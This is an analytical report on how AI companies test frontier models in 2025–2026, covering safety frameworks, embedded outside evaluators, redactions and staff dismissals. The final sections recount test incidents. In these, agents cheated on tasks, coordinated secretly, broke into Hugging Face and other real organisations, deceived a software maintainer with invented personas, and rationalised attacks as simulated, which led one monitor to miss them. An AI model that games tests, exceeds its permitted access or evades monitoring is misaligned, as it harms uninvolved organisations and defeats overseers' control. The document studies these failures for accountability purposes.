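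OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks with capability thresholds. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. The revision also let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The argument for such a clause is that a careful company achieves little by holding back alone once a competitor has released a similarly dangerous system. But each company can then justify weaker safeguards by pointing to another's, so the least careful company sets the standard for all.

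Anthropic also changed a rule just before a test result would have made it binding. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the company narrowed the security that ASL-3 requires. The standard no longer covered protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the systems that process them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements. The old rule may have been unrealistic, because such an employee is much harder to stop than an ordinary hacker, but Anthropic could have established this a year earlier, when no launch depended on the answer. The evaluation thus led Anthropic to adopt stronger safeguards for Opus 4 than it had used before, though weaker ones than it had promised.

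Anthropic's biggest retreat came in February 2026, when it gave up its pledge to pause training because it thought that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Six months later OpenAI slowed Astra because its framework still required it to. OpenAI's decision counts in favour of written commitments, since the company followed its own rule even though that meant a delay. It also weakens Anthropic's argument a little, because OpenAI didn't wait for its competitors to slow down too. But a delay of a few weeks doesn't show that any company would accept a pause with no fixed end.

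Revisions can also make the rules stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would extend its framework to cover training as well as deployment, and that it now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

### What the public record leaves out

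Outsiders see only some of the decisions that companies make. Suppose engineers find an alarming ability in an early version of a model, retrain it and launch a month late. If nobody outside the company knew the original date, the test changed the outcome without leaving any public trace. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra might also have stayed hidden. OpenAI confirmed it on the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Without that report, outsiders might have taken GPT-6.2 for the ordinary successor to GPT-6.

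Alarms that a company ignores can be just as invisible. In an invented example, a company's tests raise ten alarms. It retrains the model in response to four, before anyone outside hears of them. For three others it adds safeguards and describes them in the system card, and for the last three it explains the results away and publishes nothing. The company has acted on seven of the ten alarms, but a reader of the system cards sees only three, each with a response, which looks like a perfect record. A critic who counts only announced delays and cancellations finds no responses at all.

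Even when a company visibly responds to a test, other pressures may explain most of the response. In September 2026 OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on American government websites, and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. Without these pressures, GPT-6.1's results might not have stopped its release. OpenAI also told the White House about its plans for Astra while the administration was preparing a process for evaluating models before release. Fear of embarrassment or regulation could have made OpenAI just as cautious if the results had been weaker, or if there had been no results at all.

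Comparing models that the same company treated differently at the same time can help isolate the effect of a test. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together but gave only Opus 4 the stronger safeguards. If Anthropic had added them mainly for its image, it could have added them to both. But Opus 4 was the stronger model in general, so Anthropic might have singled it out even without the weapon-planning trial.

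The comparison for Astra is more informative. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI required its new monitoring whenever a model above a certain level of ability used tools in training or evaluations. On August 7, when it concluded that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. The evaluation, unlike the breach, can explain why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than other models from that day on.

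## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they examine?

An outside evaluator working inside an AI company could see much of what isn't public, including alarms that staff explained away. But the company decides whether to let the evaluator in, which files and people to make available, and what to remove from the report. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders much more access in 2026. METR, which has done more of this work than any other evaluator, takes no money from AI companies, so doubts about its independence mostly concern access, control over publication and personal ties.

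### From remote tests to desks in the office

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through a remote interface, often for only days or weeks, and kept much of what they learned secret. METR (2026) describes sorting such information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Some companies also required METR to submit certain reports for approval, which gave them a veto over the findings.

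Companies first widened this access by sharing early checkpoints, and then Anthropic let an outsider examine its reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's argument about sabotage instead of testing its models.

Evaluators worked inside two AI companies in 2026. One METR employee worked at Anthropic in March, and three people went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They concentrated on one week in July. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The evaluators found gaps in how both companies monitor their own AI agents, but each visit was short and covered one subject,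 so neither could show how a company behaves from month to month.

### Two pledges and what followed

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also called for evaluators to work inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable choice, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Charnock and colleagues quote Amodei as "unilaterally committing" Anthropic to the idea and describe the arrangement he pledged as ongoing. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

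Anthropic's terms followed on October 15, covering the six METR employees in its offices and its right to redact certain findings. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it presented as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments AI companies made in September. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge, and suspects the company is retreating from it. He still considers all four organisations good choices, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

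METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints and read training and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will study whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

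Goodfire's place on the list is the hardest to reconcile with independence. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its freedom. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps to fix a training run is poorly placed to tell the public whether the run was safe.

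These four assessments cover alignment, monitoring and safeguards during training and internal use, but not whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The embedded assessment that comes closest to checking a company's dangerous-capability evaluations is one that METR began at Anthropic in August, a month before Amodei's essay.

### What the terms allow

The table compares that assessment with two of the OpenAI pilots.

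| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and staff | August 12 to October 29, 2026; equal to two and a half people full-time | Four months; six people | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use; about 15 interviews | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems; some researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; past transcripts; safety-case documents |
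| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable; staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models that are only for internal use |
| What the evaluator can disclose about these limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

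Apollo's pilot involves the most labour. If all six people work full-time, they will put in about two years of work between them, compared with roughly half a year for METR at Anthropic.

Payment causes few problems in the agreements whose terms are public. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR took no payment from Anthropic either, but it used free tokens, the units by which companies charge for use of their models.

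OpenAI has more influence over who does the work and what they see. It must approve the Transluce employees in advance, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so board members could act on them even if the public never saw them.

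The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can publish only about released ones. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were in internal testing at the time. If Transluce found that OpenAI's alignment tests worked well on released models and badly on an internal one, its public report could include only the results for the released models. Transluce could add that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions, but readers would struggle to guess how.

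Several safety researchers told NPR that the OpenAI programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees are valuable because they tell evaluators what they are missing. Transluce likewise writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

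The rules on conversations limit what evaluators can learn by accident. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, so the employee can't raise a worry about a test with them privately. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. It also lets OpenAI keep an awkward remark out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may then disclose the refusal.

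OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators may ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the terms.

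Charnock and colleagues offer a standard for judging these terms. They want evaluators to have continuous, employee-like access and to get anything else they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. They also want the company to publish its response to the recommendations. OpenAI's pilots are much more limited, but two of the rights it has granted are valuable. Apollo can describe the conditions it worked under, and Transluce can list the requests that OpenAI refused, which would let readers see whether the company turned down many reasonable ones.

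### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The worry is that the acceleration could compound, since better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The answers also matter for Anthropic's own threshold for automated research, which depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress.

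Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. They also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model.

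The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR offered two explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

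METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. METR's staff disagreed on some points.

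METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Taken literally, this means that if the rate of progress has doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR said this estimate was very uncertain, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that growth in training computation did not explain the change, and it found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon do so.

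The assessment also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement is consistent with that figure, but a reader would hardly guess from it how close the company was to its own threshold.

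In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic had publicly admitted to being less confident than before, but without an outsider who could read both versions, nobody beyond the company would have known how much doubt it had left out.

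Anthropic's rating also helps determine whether outsiders must check it, because the company's policy does not automatically require a full outside review for models below this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not speaking for it, read the assessment alongside the policy and thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line.

### Conclusions without the evidence

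METR opens its reports with a statement about redactions. In its spring report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. In November, METR stated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk.

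Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason for anyone who fears a race towards more powerful AI, since helping rivals do research faster would be dangerous. But the same information is a trade secret, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The safety reason and the commercial one justify removing the same paragraphs, so readers can't tell which mattered more.

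The redactions make the conclusion hard to check. The published range of 1.1 to 2.9 is consistent with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling. METR's belief that the true figure is around two rests partly on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. A second team with the same access might therefore have reached a different figure.

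Within the terms, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. He also endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone other than the company decide who sees the withheld evidence.

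The process behind the spring report gave the companies more protection, although the report looks more open by comparison. METR let any company leave without public notice until that company had approved the use of its non-public information. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the weakest controls dropped out, the report would describe four fairly careful companies, and readers could not tell that the other two had taken part. The terms allowed this, but METR has not suggested that it happened.

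Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. But the companies had no right to approve the report. They received a draft a week before publication for information only, although METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

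A clean redaction statement is therefore a poor measure of openness, because a company that shares only harmless material has nothing to redact. Anthropic gave METR much more sensitive data in the autumn than any company needed to provide in the spring, and then withheld much of it from the public. The data probably helped METR understand Anthropic better, but because so much was withheld, readers had to take more of METR's conclusion on trust.

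### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees, who know which documents exist and which questions to ask. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October 2026 raised the possibility that employees could lose their jobs for helping evaluators. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

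OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach. In a statement quoted by the Associated Press, the company said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Wang says she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter of October 8, they denied improper dealings with METR. They also denied having leaked concerns to *The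 Information*, a technology news site, about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI had not disclosed the specific conduct behind its decision, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right. The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by sharing something useful with an evaluator, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have embarrassed it. The three report different reasons, which makes a single motive harder to establish and fits OpenAI's claim that it found several violations.

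The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI continued the work, signing a new agreement with METR the following month. The access it offered in November was narrower than Altman had promised in September, which fits the warning about access, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for narrowing it. A list of approved contacts could protect the employees on it, because they know they are allowed to talk, but employees who are not on it and have just seen colleagues escorted out of the building have good reason to say nothing.

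In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's published investigation of the Hugging Face breach weakens this claim slightly, but METR could carry it out only because OpenAI had invited it in.

### Evaluators who need the relationship

METR has openly described how this dependence affects its work. It wrote that good relationships with companies had shaped the design of the spring exercise and some smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it objected to redactions only when they were fairly serious. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader replied that METR needs the relationship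 more than the companies need the evaluation.

This can affect even an evaluator who cares only about safety. Suppose it hopes to do ten more assessments at a company, and a blunt report has a 20% chance of ending the relationship while a gentler one has a 5% chance. The blunt report would lose it an average of 2 future assessments, and the gentler one 0.5. Leaving out a minor disputed sentence to save 1.5 assessments looks sensible, but the evaluator will face the same choice in each later assessment and may never find a moment when bluntness seems worth the risk.

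Free tokens create a similar dependence. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. But it uses a significant number of free tokens, which it says go to research and engineering as well as to assessing the companies that supply them. If a company withdrew its tokens, METR would have to buy them or do less work.

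Evaluators and safety staff also know each other, hire each other and often share a view of AI. An Anthropic employee started the collaboration that brought METR into the company in March, and Joe Benton has since left Anthropic's safety team for METR. These ties help evaluators find people who understand the systems, but may also lead them to assume good faith where a stranger would ask for proof. Shared beliefs are also a problem because they make it hard to tell whether Anthropic would allow an unwelcome finding to be published. It allowed METR to publish its finding that AI is speeding up research, but that finding matched what Amodei had been saying, and a fast-improving product may appeal to investors.

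METR's record is the best answer to this criticism. In the spring, METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate. In November it went further and questioned how the company had described its own estimates. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. METR stands by its spring conclusions despite the compromises it described, and it wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to evaluators and the public. It also says the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability. Transluce similarly writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of public oversight.

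Public announcements give evaluators some protection. A company that took part in the spring exercise could have left without anyone noticing, but METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI's agreements with four organisations are now public. If either company ended an arrangement just after a critical report, journalists would ask why. Having several evaluators should also help, because a company can portray one critic as unreasonable more easily than four. The protection is weaker when an arrangement has a fixed end date, because the company can just let it lapse.

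Even with better protection, evaluators would have no authority over the companies they examine. METR could publish its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold, but it could not make the company change its rating, add a safeguard or slow down. For now, evaluators' influence depends largely on what they can tell other people. NPR reports that METR's November findings led some people in the field to call for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI, though they had not seen most of the evidence for those findings.

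## Can the tests themselves cause harm?

A test that shows more of what a model can do may also let it do more damage. In 2026, AI models under test broke into real organisations' computer systems several times. The main cases all occurred in cybersecurity tests, where the model is given tools and told to attack a target. A written biology test carries little of this risk, because the model only answers questions.

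### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran this test itself in July to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran it without the instructions, classifiers and automatic reviews that restrain its released models. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning didn't cover the test either.

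A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately but communicated on an improvised message board. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took login details and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The Decoder reports that they also compromised login details on four other platforms. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

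The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

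In late May, OpenAI's staff had seen some unauthorised internet access and an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI's security alarm went off on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced an attack. OpenAI later calculated that if its reasoning monitors had been running, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

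OpenAI paused some of its work, extended its monitoring, and locked away the research model. It also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can restart it, and began rewarding models in training for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. Anthropic ran all four tests in environments built by Irregular, an outside security firm. The models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that guard against misuse. They were told they had no internet access,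 but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

| Model | What it did | Known damage | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems when it could not abandon its task | No details published | Anthropic has not yet studied this closely |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name | Took login details and user data; deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
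| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | 15 systems ran it; the model reached a security company's database | Argued that the internet was simulated and carried on |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets | Broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic halted its cyber tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs. The two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic resumed internal tests with a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the model can carry it out. Outside testers who use its unreleased models without cyber safeguards must now agree to isolate their tests, state what is off limits, monitor every run live and check beforehand that each task can be solved.

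Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. By September it regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

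### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models internet access in its own test, so that they could work as a human attacker would, and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but thought several attempts had failed only narrowly.

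Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, or about 3%. These rates are rough guides at best because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI ended the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity. It now requires staff to justify any internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

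### Does better measurement have to be riskier?

A weaker or better-guarded model would be safer to test, but the result would reveal less. Anthropic adds that cyber tests favour persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. If one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the chance of at least one such failure in 20,000 runs is 86%.

However, testers don't have to remove every safeguard. A classifier that stops a model from writing an attack hides the skill they want to measure, but they can keep a monitor that stops the model from attacking a stranger's server, because that server was never part of the test. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Some of the July damage therefore didn't improve the measurement,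 particularly the damage that agents did while looking for answers to tasks that may have had none.

Sealing a test off from the internet makes it less realistic, so it may underestimate how much a model could help criminals, who do have internet access. Monitors are also fallible. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. In Anthropic's tests, its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

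Moving the tests out of the company would not remove the danger. A test by AISI, a government body, still went wrong. Irregular's environments caused problems for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in August, one of its models broke into a real website that shared a name with the fictional target. A single supplier's mistake can affect several companies' models at once. Anthropic had spent much of the spring strengthening its security, but it concedes that this work overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". But the most extensive breach, at Hugging Face, happened in a test that OpenAI ran on its own infrastructure. Isolation and monitoring seem to matter more than who employs the testers.

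Defenders of testing can also argue that discovering such behaviour in a test is better than discovering it after release. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", and AISI considers this the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did. But it lets some partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, so the same recklessness could have appeared in their work.

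A sealed copy of the internet might have revealed the problem without harming anyone. Anthropic later built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, and that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, but only after stating, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The result therefore doesn't show how they would behave on the real internet. The accidents provided evidence that a safe test could not fully replace, but they harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part.

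### Tests as targets

Tests might also do harm by helping companies build more capable models. A company that can measure an ability can try to raise the score. If a program can grade the task, the company can train a model on it with reinforcement learning. Some critics therefore fear that people who write tests of dangerous abilities are doing part of the developers' work.

This worry is strongest for tests of AI research, because a model that speeds up research is one of the most valuable things an AI company could have. In September, METR gave Claude Mythos 5.2 a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR relied heavily on the model's strong result when it judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. A developer would want its model to be good at this kind of work even if nobody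 considered the skill dangerous.

The best reason to think that tests of AI's research ability do little to speed up AI development is that the leading companies already measure how much AI helps their own researchers, and would do so even without a safety team. A single test also covers only a small part of research, so training a model for it may not help much with the rest. Developers outside these companies have fewer measures and gain more from a good public test.

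People who worry about AI risk have mostly accepted this trade-off. Before offering grants for new tests of AI agents and other measurements, a charitable funder asked 47 experienced people in the field whether the work would do more good than harm. Thirty replied, and 25 of them were positive. They were judging tests that outsiders would build, which are probably more likely to speed up AI development because publishing a well-made set of tasks could help developers that lack good ones. A company's internal tests don't help weaker competitors in this way unless the company releases the tasks or someone leaks them.

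Companies have less reason to train a model to do well on a biological weapons test, since the ability attracts few customers and can trigger costly safeguards. A company that knew the questions might even be tempted to train its model to do badly on those topics, which would lower the score more than the danger. But a developer that improves its model for drug companies may raise the score without meaning to, because the stand-in tasks often measure ordinary laboratory skills, such as explaining why an experiment failed.

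Cybersecurity falls between AI research and biology, because the skills that serve an attacker also help a company defend itself. *It was in the system card*, an essay on the summer's incidents, notes that Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. This is the company's own account of one model. Even without such training, a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at hacking.

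There is little direct evidence that companies train models towards dangerous-capability tests. METR suggested that Anthropic's competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, but it was referring to benchmarks in general. There is better evidence that training on badly designed tasks makes models behave worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that the model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to give advice on biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. OpenAI likewise found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face breach. A company that trained on flawed tests could therefore make its model more dangerous to test, whether or not the model became more capable.

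### Publishing the details

Developers and outside evaluators both have reasons for secrecy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that developers want to protect their systems from evaluators, while evaluators want to keep their questions from developers so the test stays valid. The public also has an interest in the details, but some people would misuse them.

Even a plain score can help an attacker. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of dangerous biological requests in one test, while the best models refused more than 90%. Someone who wanted a chatbot's help with a pathogen could use these results to choose one. But customers and regulators can use the same results to press OpenAI for better safeguards, and without them they might assume that all the leading models were equally well protected. Delaying publication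 until the company fixes the problem, as is done with software flaws, works for weak refusals, which can be corrected with more training or a better classifier. It works less well for a model whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall the copies.

Descriptions of elicitation are harder to publish safely, because the full account that readers need to judge a test would also help criminals get more out of a model. The risk depends on the method. Anyone can copy a prompt, but members of the public can't give a closed model extra training without the company's permission, though they could try the same training on a model with public weights. Companies could safely disclose more about how long they spent on elicitation, how many attempts they allowed and how much each technique raised the score, while keeping the most useful prompts and training data private.

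The summer's incidents are evidence that publishing even a little can prevent harm. On July 21, OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began its own search two days later and by July 24 had found its first three cases, one of which dated back to April. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might have kept using the faulty environments.

Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details within days of the announcement. A week after it, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the long account from Hugging Face, the victim, with the short one from OpenAI, whose models had done the damage. OpenAI had promised a technical report after its review, and it published 37 pages on August 26. Long before that, it had told the maker of one affected program about a flaw that its agents had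 exploited. AISI similarly worked with GitHub, whose site its agents had misused, to clean up before it published. Anthropic released the record of the Mythos 5 attack so that others could study it, but at first withheld the other records to protect the victims.

A company can also protect itself by limiting what an outside investigation covers. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The investigators produced 91 pages, but the period they mainly examined began more than a month after OpenAI's staff first saw warning signs. Other companies could have learned a lot from an account of why those warnings went unheeded, which would have been of little use to attackers.

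Apollo Research, like Brundage and colleagues, proposes that an outsider read the sensitive material and publish only a conclusion. That keeps dangerous details away from attackers, but the outsider may need the company's permission to publish anything. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information for its tests (METR, 2026).

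## Do internal evaluations make deployment look acceptable and delay binding rules?

Testing inside AI companies could also do harm by making binding rules look unnecessary, although its defenders think it helps bring them about. If company testing displaces regulation, we would expect companies to cite it when they oppose a bill, and lawmakers to settle for self-reports. If it helps bring regulation about, we would expect laws to adopt the tests and then add outside checks and a power to stop a release.

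Neither prediction has fully come true so far. California, New York and Illinois have made companies' safety frameworks compulsory, and Illinois also requires outside audits, but none of the three states has given officials a specific power to stop a release.

### What each measure requires

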